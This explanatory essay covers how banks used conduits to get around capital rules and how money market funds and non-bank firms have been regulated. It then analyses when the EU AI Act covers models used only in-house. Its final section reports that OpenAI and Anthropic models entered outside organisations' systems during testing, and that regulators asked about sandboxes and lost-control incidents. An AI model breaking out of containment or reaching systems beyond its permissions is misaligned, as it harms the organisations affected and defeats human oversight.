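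*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) counted 301 conduits with $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding at the start of 2007. Commercial banks sponsored 74 percent of it by value. Investors thought the paper was safe because almost every sponsor guaranteed it. The capital rules for these guarantees depended on their type. A credit guarantee requires the bank to pay off maturing paper whatever has happened to the conduit's assets, while a liquidity guarantee requires it to pay only if the assets are not in default. Regulators treated the credit guarantee as equivalent to holding the assets and the liquidity guarantee as help with a temporary shortage of cash.

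Under the Basel accord of 1988, an international agreement on bank capital, a bank with $100 billion of ordinary corporate loans had to hold capital of at least 8 percent against them, or $8 billion. If the bank moved the loans to a conduit, it still needed $8 billion if it gave a credit guarantee, but it needed no capital if it gave a liquidity guarantee. In July 2004 the US banking agencies began to count a tenth of the amount covered by a liquidity guarantee, so the bank then needed 8 percent of $10 billion, or $800 million.

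| How the bank backs $100 billion of loans | Share of the full charge | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Holds them on its own balance sheet | 100 percent | $8 billion |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100 percent | $8 billion |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US rules before July 2004 | None | $0 |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US rules from July 2004 | 10 percent | $0.8 billion |
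| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, standard version of the later Basel II accord | 20 percent | $1.6 billion |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, Spain and Portugal | 100 percent | $8 billion |

The percentages come from Acharya and colleagues. The dollar figures are based on the 8 percent minimum and loans counted at full weight. Basel II gave highly rated assets a lower weight, which would reduce the capital charge further.

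These savings were unreasonable because the bank still bore the risk of bad loans. It kept that risk because of how the contracts defined default. Typically an asset was in default only once a rating agency had downgraded it below investment grade or late payments had passed a set level, and both happen slowly. Half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days, so investors who heard bad news could decline to renew and have the bank repay them in full before the assets were formally in default. The guarantee therefore covered credit losses in practice, although it legally counted as a liquidity guarantee.

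The rating agency Moody's described this openly in a 2003 guide, as Acharya and colleagues point out. It explained that a bank would need capital to lend directly but could serve the same customers through a conduit without holding any extra capital.

### The accountants' attempt to close the gap

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, nearly ended the arrangement. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles before it collapsed in 2001, and FASB responded with a test based on who bore a vehicle's risks and rewards. By December 2003 its new standard required banks to put their conduits back on their balance sheets, which would ordinarily have subjected the conduits' assets to the full capital charge.

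In July 2004 the banking agencies permanently let banks leave conduit assets out when calculating risk-based capital, even if the accounts included them, and set the one-tenth charge for liquidity guarantees. This raised the capital required in the example from nothing to $800 million, but banks had been facing a possible $8 billion. Conduit paper, which had stopped growing in late 2001 when FASB began its review, started growing again in late 2004. The amount that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

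US banks also had to meet a simpler test, which compared capital with total assets regardless of risk. The 2004 exemption did not help with this test, but an accounting standard let a bank keep a conduit off its books if an outsider took on most of the conduit's expected loss. That loss was tiny because few such assets had defaulted. By one estimate that Acharya and colleagues cite, the notes that banks sold to outsiders for this purpose came to about 0.1 percent of conduit assets, or $100 million on $100 billion. The outsider covered the losses of a normal year, but the bank was still exposed to disastrous ones. Citibank reported restructuring two large conduits in this way, with $93 billion of paper between them.

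The conduits therefore involve two different failures. FASB wrote a rule about economic substance, but banks met its numerical test without changing the economic substance of their arrangements. Regulators knew about the conduits when they deliberately granted the capital exemption, so the exemption was not a case of a rule falling behind a change in delivery.

### August 2007, and who paid

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held US mortgage securities, because it could no longer value them. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight conduit paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Fed's benchmark rate. Lenders, mostly money market funds, pulled out their money as depositors do in a bank run, by declining to renew their loans. Conduit paper outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

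To find out why banks had set up conduits and who bore the losses, Acharya and colleagues assembled Moody's reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009 and records of nearly 780,000 sales of conduit paper around the time of the run. They also followed 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity-guaranteed conduits. Conduit paper averaged 25 percent of a bank's equity, and was about 10 percentage points lower when the ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation higher. The official capital ratio was a much weaker predictor of conduit use, as one would expect if banks' use of conduits was raising that ratio.

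Thinly capitalised banks seem to have used conduits to save capital, rather than simply because they liked them as investments. Conduits with credit guarantees were nearly the same product without the capital saving, so banks drawn to conduits as investments should have liked these too. Acharya and colleagues found no link between a bank's equity and its use of credit guarantees. Credit-guaranteed paper made up only 13 percent of the market, so this comparison rests on a fairly small amount of activity. Evidence from Spain and Portugal supports it, though. Regulators there required banks to hold the full amount of capital against conduit assets, and the countries' banks sponsored no conduits.

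The losses fell almost entirely on the banks. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got all of their money back. Conduits with weaker guarantees had more trouble renewing their paper, and some of their investors lost a little, but only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. Shareholders seem to have recognized the banks' exposure quickly. Shares in a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity returned 1.1 percentage points less over three days than shares in a bank with none.

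At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $92.7 billion of paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's $90.9 billion of core capital. ABN Amro of the Netherlands had $68.6 billion of conduit paper and $31.2 billion of core capital. Because the conduits were not truly separate from their sponsors, the run hurt the insured banks that capital rules existed to protect, which had set aside very little for it, rather than the people who bought the paper.

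### The Reserve Primary Fund

The money market funds had their own run a year later. The Reserve Primary Fund, part of the family that Bent and Brown had started, held about $785 million of commercial paper from the investment bank Lehman Brothers, a little over 1 percent of its assets. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Investors had asked for tens of billions of dollars back by the time the fund announced the next day that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of $1.

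A loss of three cents would be ordinary for a stock fund. Money market customers rushed to withdraw because they had treated their shares as cash, and because those who left first could still collect a full dollar at the expense of those who stayed. Within about a week, investors took some $300 billion out of prime funds, which bought company and bank debt. Companies that relied on the funds to pay wages and suppliers struggled to borrow. On 19 September the Treasury offered to guarantee money market fund shares for a fee, and the Fed began lending to banks that bought assets from the funds. The withdrawals then slowed.

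The Reserve Primary Fund's investors eventually recovered about 99 cents on the dollar. Money market funds had not paid for insurance for decades, but they received it within four days of needing it.

### Goodhart's boundary problem

In the middle of the crisis, the economist Charles Goodhart named the general pattern in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). He argued that regulation that "actually bites" penalises firms inside the perimeter relative to those just outside it, so money and business flow to the unregulated side. The problem therefore grows as the rule becomes more effective.

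The conduit figures show how strong the incentive can be. Suppose the $100 billion of loans earns $1 billion a year after funding costs and defaults. That is a return of 12.5 percent on $8 billion of capital, but 125 percent on $800 million. Few bank executives could justify choosing the lower return to their shareholders.

Flows can also reverse. *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets* (Arseneau, Brang and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in a panic, the same lenders leave unregulated firms and return to the protected sector. The boundary thus makes credit grow faster in good times and shrink faster in bad ones.

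Goodhart applied the argument to popular reforms, including his own. "Narrow banking" would require banks to back deposits with only very safe assets, and riskier lending would presumably move elsewhere. He and Avinash Persaud had proposed capital requirements that vary over time and with conditions, which would also widen the gap in costs between banks and their competitors. Goodhart accepts that critics of any boundary will be partly right that it causes inefficiency, unequal competition and higher borrowing costs.

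The argument seems sound, but firms move business outside the regulated perimeter only if a cheaper legal form gives them nearly the same result. Spanish and Portuguese rules were as strict as any, yet banks there had nothing to gain from a conduit because the capital charge was the same whether they held assets themselves or through the conduit. Regulated banks also get benefits, such as insured deposits and loans from the central bank, which a firm will weigh against the costs of regulation.

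### Measuring the perimeter

Arseneau and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board tried to measure the unregulated share of US finance. They sorted the assets of financial institutions from 1980 to 2020 by whether some authority supervised the holder's financial soundness. Unregulated institutions held about 35 percent of the assets until the late 1990s, and their share then fell to about 25 percent. If regulation steadily drove finance out of regulated institutions, that share should have grown.

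Whether that contradicts Goodhart depends largely on what counts as regulated. The study treats money market funds and stockbroking firms as regulated because the SEC oversees them, so it does not count the movement of savings from banks to money market funds as a move out of regulation. Pension funds, which are hardly prone to runs, count as unregulated and make up a large part of that group. The study leaves out hedge funds and private equity firms because the data do not report them separately. By its estimate, they would add assets worth about 12 percent of US annual output, and leaving them out makes regulation look more extensive than it is.

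The same data do show that deposit-taking institutions' share of regulated assets fell from about two-thirds in the early 1980s to one-third by the early 2000s. The Fed's stress tests, which check whether large banks could survive a severe recession, now cover only about 20 percent of regulated assets.

Arseneau and colleagues also compared short-term swings in the unregulated share with swings in credit. In the first twenty years of data, credit booms coincided with a shift towards regulated institutions (a correlation of −0.67). In the last twenty, booms coincided with a shift towards unregulated ones (0.40), including during the boom before 2008. Goodhart's account fits only the second period. The researchers make no claim about causes, and two or three credit cycles would be too few to support one.

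The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, found that non-banks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51 percent of the world's financial assets. Their assets grew by 9.4 percent that year, while banks' assets grew by 4.7 percent. Part of the difference came from rising asset prices rather than from business moving out of banks.

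The 51 percent also includes pension funds and insurers. The FSB's narrow measure is a better guide to shadow banking because it covers activities more likely to create bank-like weaknesses, such as reliance on funding that can be withdrawn suddenly. By this measure, shadow banking held $76.3 trillion, or 15.4 percent of all financial assets, up from 14.5 percent a year earlier, according to Investment Executive's *Shadow banks outrunning banks’ growth*. The FSB also reported severe gaps in regulators' data on private credit, the loans that investment funds make directly to companies.

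### Evasion, or a better product?

Many scholars think evasion of bank regulation explains only part of shadow banking's growth. Schwarcz considers technology the main catalyst, because it let non-banks offer new products quickly and cheaply, and treats regulatory arbitrage as a contributing factor. He quotes law professor Donald Langevoort, who points to institutions' heavy demand for short-term debt. Big companies and investment funds often have far more cash than deposit insurance covers. For them, a bank account is an unsecured loan to one bank, and short-term debt spread across several issuers may well look safer.

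Shadow banking can also make credit cheaper for reasons unrelated to regulation. Schwarcz compares borrowing from a bank to buying retail, because the bank adds a markup to what it pays to borrow. A company that sells its loans or unpaid invoices to a special-purpose vehicle, which then borrows from investors, avoids the markup. Spreading lending across many smaller firms may also let one fail without endangering the rest. Schwarcz adds that funding long-term needs with short-term borrowing is a problem across the whole financial system, including banks.

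The rival view has a good case for money market funds. They kept growing after the interest ceilings on bank deposits ended, which suggests that customers liked the product. But regulation may still have contributed to that growth, since the funds paid no insurance premiums and held no bank capital, and banks could not pay interest on business current accounts until 2011.

Demand for safe paper explains conduits less well. It explains why money market funds bought what conduits sold, but not why banks chose liquidity guarantees over credit guarantees, why poorly capitalised banks did so most, or why Spanish banks stayed out of conduits. The two accounts are compatible, since investors wanted something like a deposit and the capital rules determined the legal form in which banks supplied it. The distinction matters to a regulator mainly in choosing a remedy. Equalising the charge should bring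 firms back if they left only to avoid a rule, but if customers prefer the new form, it will stay and the regulator has to deal with the risk there.

### Repairing the rules for conduits and money funds

The fix for conduits was simpler. FASB tightened its consolidation standard in 2009, and in January 2010 the US banking agencies withdrew the exemption that let banks leave consolidated conduits out of their risk-based capital calculations. A bank that controlled a conduit and bore its main risks now generally needed the same capital as if it held the assets itself. The market never regained its former size, though the new rules were only partly responsible because the run had already frightened investors away. The rules were roughly the same as Spain's approach, and they left banks little to gain from holding assets through a conduit instead of directly.

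Money market funds were harder to reform, partly because only the SEC could write their rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), in which the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. Its members widely agreed that the funds remained dangerous, but as Arseneau and colleagues note, the council could identify the risk and help design reforms, not adopt them. In 2012 the SEC's chair could not get a majority of commissioners to support a proposal, so the council published its own recommendations.

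In 2010 the SEC required money market funds to hold more cash-like assets. In 2014 it required prime funds for institutions to let their share price move with the value of their assets, and it allowed a prime fund's board to charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total. Investors moved about $1 trillion from prime funds to funds that buy government debt before the rules took effect in October 2016. This shift probably did more for stability than the changes required of the remaining prime funds.

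In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors ran again. Prime funds open to outside institutions lost about 30 percent of their assets in two weeks, even though their share prices now floated. The 30 percent threshold for suspending withdrawals appears to have made the run worse, because investors could see a fund approaching it and had reason to leave before the board could block withdrawals. The Fed revived its 2008 lending programme within days. In 2023 the SEC removed the power to suspend withdrawals at that threshold, raised the minimum holdings of liquid assets and required institutional prime funds to charge departing investors a fee on days of heavy withdrawals. No crisis has tested those rules yet.

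In Arseneau and colleagues' data for early 2020, regulated institutions' assets rose from $75.4 trillion to $79.1 trillion in two quarters, while unregulated institutions' assets stayed at about $28.2 trillion. They cautiously interpret this as a flight to the safety of the regulated sector, as Goodhart would predict. But they also classify the prime funds that suffered the run as regulated, so SEC regulation was evidently not the kind of protection investors were looking for.

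### Designating firms one at a time

Section 113 of Dodd-Frank was a more ambitious reform. It lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council place a non-bank financial company under Fed supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree. The company need not take deposits or call itself a bank, so changing its legal form would not prevent the council from placing it under supervision.

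The council has designated four firms under this power, and none remains on the list.

| Firm | Designated | Left the list | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| American International Group (AIG), insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council reversed its decision after AIG had reduced its debts and trading |
| GE Capital, lender | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council reversed its decision after GE Capital had sold more than half its assets |
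| Prudential Financial, insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council reversed its decision after a new analysis |
| MetLife, insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court struck down the designation |

GE Capital is the best example of the designation power working. It had relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and it escaped designation by selling businesses and borrowing for longer terms, which made it less dangerous. Its parent also had commercial reasons to retreat from finance, so designation may have hastened a retreat already under way. Prudential had not shrunk when the council released it. The council, under a new administration, had changed its mind about the risk.

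MetLife challenged its designation in court. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, and had acted arbitrarily by refusing to consider what designation would cost the company. The council had assumed that MetLife was in trouble and examined only what would follow. That approach has some merit, since few people in 2006 would have thought AIG likely to collapse. But the ruling meant that every later candidate for designation could sue on similar grounds. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018.

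Since then, the council has mostly revised its own guidance. In 2019, it committed to addressing risky activities across a market before considering any single firm, and to designating a firm only if the benefits justified the costs. It also cut the process from three stages to two and created "off ramps", chances for a company to fix a problem before or after designation, according to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). In 2023, under the Biden administration, the council dropped the activities-first approach, the cost-benefit test and the assessment of how likely a firm was to fail, as Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) recount.

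In March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed reversing its policy again. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the draft as largely reinstating the 2019 framework and raising the threshold for designation. The council voted for it unanimously and said it would consider obstacles to economic growth when identifying risks, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. The guidance was still unfinished in July, according to the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. The official summary of the September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), lists no vote on it.

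Supporters of the activities-first approach reasonably argue that if several firms do the same risky thing, singling out one of them shifts its business to the others, which is Goodhart's problem on a smaller scale. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the council, also asks whether bank-like regulation would reduce the risks of a company that is not a bank. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that Gould worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer. The approach's weakness is that the council can only recommend that another agency regulate an activity, and its experience with money market funds shows how long that can take.

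The wording of the guidance may matter less than either side supposes. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by inspectors general from the financial agencies, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. Officials said that no company had come up for designation. About eight months of that period fell under the looser 2023 guidance, which is too short a time to judge it fairly. The inspectors found no failure to carry out the law, since other committees were watching for risks. They suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

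## The EU AI Act: when a model counts as placed on the market

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, applies to AI much of the legal framework that Europe built for the safety of toys, lifts and medical devices. As in that framework, most of a provider's duties depend on its placing a product on the market. This trigger fairly clearly covers models that stay on their developer's servers, unlike the GPL's duty to share source code, which doesn't apply to hosted software. It is much less clear whether the trigger covers models that a developer uses or tests only in-house, and in 2026 such models became the subject of the Act's first serious enforcement dispute.

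### A trigger made for physical goods

Since the 1980s, the EU has regulated many manufactured goods by setting safety requirements in law. Once the manufacturer shows that its product meets them, the product can go on sale in every member state. The duties apply when a firm places the product on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A 2008 regulation on market surveillance used these definitions, and later product laws have repeated them. The European Commission explains how to apply them in its handbook, the Blue Guide.

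Suppose a Danish firm makes 10,000 wooden trains. The firm places each train on the market separately, when it sells that train to a wholesaler. Trains still in the firm's warehouse are not yet on the market. If stricter rules take effect in March, shops can generally keep selling the trains that the wholesaler bought in February, but any that the firm sells in April must meet the new rules.

A factory may build a metal press for its own use and never supply it to anyone else, but the press can crush a worker's hand as easily as one bought from a dealer. EU machinery law therefore applies both when a machine is placed on the market and when it is put into service, meaning first used in the EU for its intended purpose.

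The AI Act uses both triggers. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market, and Article 3(10) defines making available much as older product law does. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either for first use by a deployer (a person or firm that uses the system professionally) or "for own use in the Union". The last phrase covers developers who build a system and use it themselves.

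### Systems enter service, but models do not

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and firms can build it into many products. An AI system is a working product that combines a model with an interface and any other components people need to use it. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models behind it are general-purpose models.

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. It does not mention putting a model into service. This is partly because the Commission's 2021 proposal dealt only with AI systems. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, and they pictured a model as a component that its maker supplies to other firms. Putting into service also requires an intended purpose,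 which a general-purpose model hardly has until someone builds it into a system. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, raises the possibility that lawmakers saw no need to mention putting a model into service, because a model becomes useful only as part of a system.

The omission matters because the Act sets different duties for systems and models. Most of the duties for systems concern high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, security or fundamental rights, for example. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A lab's in-house coding agent could therefore count as a system put into service and still be subject to few duties, unless the model inside it also counts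 as placed on the market.

Two exclusions narrow the Act further. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) similarly leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

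### Access by API counts

The AI Act's trigger is the provider supplying the model for use, even if it never hands over a copy, whereas the GPL's main duty applies only when someone hands over a copy. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lists APIs, downloads and physical copies among the ways to place a model on the market.

According to the European Commission's summary of its July 2025 guidelines, a model is on the market once it is first available in the EU through an API, a download, a cloud service, an application or any other means. The Commission also counts some uses inside the developer's own firm. The table's categories come from that summary and Recital 97, and its examples are hypothetical.

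| What the developer does with the model | Does the model count as placed on the EU market? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Yes | A student in Lyon downloads them |
| Offers an API | Yes | An Estonian firm's program sends requests to servers in Oregon |
| Offers it through a cloud service | Yes | A German bank uses it on a cloud company's platform |
| Builds it into an application | Yes | Subscribers in Spain reach it through a phone app |
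| Uses it in an internal process that is essential to a product or service for others | Yes | It checks every customer's request for signs of abuse |
| Uses it in an internal process that affects the rights of people in the EU | Yes | It ranks applicants for jobs in the Paris office |
| Uses it in other internal processes | Generally no, though the position of the most capable models is disputed | It summarises staff meetings |

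The Act still applies to a developer that switches from publishing weights to offering an API, and the switch may add duties. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for firms that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. Lawmakers deliberately favoured open release for models without systemic risk.

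The categories for internal use are harder to apply. A lab's unreleased model might write training code, generate data for the next commercial model and test that model's safeguards. If every customer's request passes through a model, the lab would struggle to argue that the model is inessential. But if the unreleased model writes half the code behind the API, the Commission could argue that the service depends on it, and the lab could reply that its engineers could do the same work more slowly without it. The Commission's summary gives no test for how much dependence makes a process essential.

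The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on its own reading. This matters a great deal for internal use but little for API access, where the Act's wording and Recital 97 both support the Commission.

The date a model first becomes available also determines when its provider must comply. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. A model first offered through an API in July 2025 therefore got two more years than one that appeared in September, even if the two were nearly identical. The same principle applies to physical products such as toys, but old stock sells out, while a provider can keep offering a hosted model for as long as it chooses.

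### Keeping a model out of the EU

The Act applies to any developer in the world that places a model on the EU market, but a developer can choose not to place its model there. The July 2025 guidelines also cover the case where someone else brings the model into that market.

Suppose a Korean lab publishes a model's weights and a Spanish company builds them into a chatbot for Spanish customers. If the lab has not excluded the EU, the Commission regards the lab as the model's provider, and the model counts as placed on the market when the chatbot is. If the lab has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the Spanish company becomes the provider of both the model and the chatbot.

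This ensures that someone is responsible for the model, but it may be the wrong firm. The Spanish company would have to document training it did not carry out and publish a summary of data it may never have seen. It would have a model provider's duties without changing any weights, whereas a firm that modifies a model already on the EU market is normally exempt from them. A careful company would probably choose another model, so the rule may work mainly as a deterrent.

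Exclusions can be hard to interpret. Meta's terms for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 families withhold rights from people who live in the EU and companies based there, but let Europeans use finished products that contain the models. A developer that permits such products has arguably not excluded use in the EU.

A model that its developer does not offer in the EU can still affect people there. For example, criminals in another country can use it against a Dutch hospital. The Act's rules for models depend on supply to the EU, so they would not apply to the developer merely because the victim was Dutch.

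### Models that stay in-house

Developers often use a model internally before they sell it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The Act does not state whether it covers a model during this internal use, or a model that never goes on sale.

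Pistillo considers the Act's scope here an open question but concludes that it probably covers most internal use. Pistillo gives several arguments for this, some much stronger than others. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the analysis.

| Provision | How it could cover internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
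| Article 2(1)(a), putting a system into service | The developer supplies the system for its own use in the EU | It applies to systems, not models |
| Article 2(1)(a), placing on the market | Using a system or model in the developer's own business counts as commercial supply | It strains the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| Article 2(1)(b), deployers in the EU | Staff in an EU office use the system | It brings in a deployer's duties, not a model provider's |
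| Article 2(1)(c), output used in the EU | Staff in the EU use the results of a system that runs elsewhere | It applies to systems, and only if the output reaches the EU |
| Recital 97, a model inside a system | A model counts as placed on the market once the developer puts its own system containing it into service | A recital cannot create a legal rule |

The first route is the strongest for AI systems. The definition of putting into service expressly includes the provider's own use, and the definition of an AI system does not depend on who uses it. If a US lab gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent that it has not released, the lab has supplied a system for its own use in the EU. The outcome is less clear if the Dublin engineers only read code that the agent wrote in California. Article 2(1)(c) might apply, since they are using the system's output in the EU.

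The argument about commercial activity is weaker. Pistillo draws on the Blue Guide, which describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, and on the EU's deforestation regulation, which includes use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a lab places a model on the market whenever it gives its staff in the EU access to the model for work. But "placing on the market" would then cover nearly everything that "putting into service" covers, and lawmakers would have had little reason to define both. The Act also refers to use "on the Union market" in one definition and use "in the Union" in the other. Pistillo acknowledges these doubts, but the Commission gives the reading some support by including internal processes among its examples of placing on the market.

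For general-purpose models, Pistillo finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. Under the recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A lab usually gives its staff a model with an interface, tools and permission to read or change files, which together turn the model into a system. The lab then puts that system into service for its own use, so the Dublin engineers' coding agent would bring the unreleased model under the Act.

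The argument depends heavily on Recital 97. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. A court would therefore have to decide whether Recital 97 clarifies what it means to place a model on the market or adds a new way of doing so.

Recital 97 also has an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. A provider's obligations for its own model should "in any case" not apply when it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception seems to exclude much of what the recital would otherwise cover, and it is the basis for the last row of the Commission's list. But the next sentence of the recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and a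 lab's best unreleased model will usually be in that group. One can read that sentence as overriding the exception for internal use, or as a reminder that providers have extra duties for such models once they are on the market.

Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to a lab's modest in-house tools but not to the models most likely to cause serious harm. EU courts give weight to a law's purpose, so this argument could help the Commission. But Pistillo also cites the view that the Act's obligations for general-purpose models are a lighter version of those for systems. If so, lawmakers may have accepted this difference in coverage.

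The Act seems likely to cover in-house systems that staff in the EU use, and there is a respectable but uncertain case that it also covers the models inside them. Every argument for coverage requires some link to the EU. A lab that let only its staff in San Francisco use a model, and kept the results there, would have a strong argument that the Act did not apply.

### Whether AI research is exempt

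A lab that uses a model to develop better models may argue that this is scientific research, which Article 2(6) excludes. Pistillo reads the exclusion narrowly, because it covers only models and systems developed specifically for scientific research and used for nothing else. A model that a lab uses for research, customer support and legal drafting would not qualify. According to Recital 25, other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when used for research.

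But a lab could build a model solely to automate AI research. It would then matter what "scientific" means, which the Act does not define. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, and Pistillo looks for the difference in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, experiments count as scientific research if they are done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while work to develop a product or scale up its production is product-oriented.

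For AI, this comparison suggests judging work by its scale and purpose. By both measures, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific, while using thousands of copies of a model to design its commercial successor would be product-oriented. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, would usually be scientific because it doesn't directly improve a product.

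But chemicals law may not be the best guide. Pistillo notes that the EU's data protection regulation gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded research. A lab's lawyers would presumably prefer that comparison. Apollo Research accepts in its summary that the Commission might also treat some very large projects as scientific, by analogy with CERN's particle accelerator.

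The exclusion's reference to "AI systems or AI models" raises a further difficulty. Suppose a lab builds a general-purpose model that it already sells into a system solely for scientific experiments. The system might qualify for the exclusion even though the model does not. Pistillo does not resolve this point.

Article 2(8), which excludes work done before a product reaches the market, fits this account more easily. Pistillo reads it as covering everything, including training, before the first deployment of any kind, and as ending when the lab starts using the model in-house. If internal use does not count as deployment, the exclusion lasts much longer, and it never ends for a model that stays in-house.

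### Duties that begin with training

The Commission takes a broader view of when duties begin. It told Soares that the provider of an advanced model must assess and mitigate systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.

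The Act excludes work before a product reaches the market, which seems to conflict with this. Pistillo resolves much of the conflict by separating two questions: whether the Act covers a model at all, and how far back the duties extend once it does. The systemic-risk duties in Article 55 cover risks that stem from a model's development. Providers can show compliance through the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which also commits them to assess risks during development and to proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

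Suppose a lab starts pre-training a model in January, gives it to its staff in June and sells it in the EU from October. From October, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask what risk assessments the lab made in January and June. It is much less clear what the office could require in March. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 training operations, which may well be before training ends. But the Commission's summary describes this duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market", so a lab that planned to keep the model to itself could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

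Under the Commission's reading, a duty that depends on market entry also covers earlier risks if the lab intends to sell the model. This resolves much of the timing problem, at least in theory. For a model that the lab never intends to sell, the Commission still needs one of Pistillo's routes.

Whether a model has been placed on the market also depends on what counts as a single model. Under the July 2025 guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. A staff-only version without safeguards is therefore part of the same model as the public version, and the duties attached to the public version should extend to it. If the lab starts a new pre-training run and keeps the result in-house, that result is a separate model that may never reach the market.

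### The first test

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models entered outside organisations' computer systems during testing. The timing was awkward for the Commission, whose powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. From that date the AI Office could demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web. It could also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

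The AI Office has sole authority over these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) but a small staff. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people, and Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

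On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal questions, headed "Simple request for information", with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received requests. According to Soares, the Commission asked how they secured their models, whether they allowed independent testing and how they monitored models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it also asked about copyright.

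Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the expert panel more detail in a speech on 9 October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions on security included whether providers ran models in environments the models could not break out of. The European Commission said the panel had met specially to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. Virkkunen said the same day that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026).

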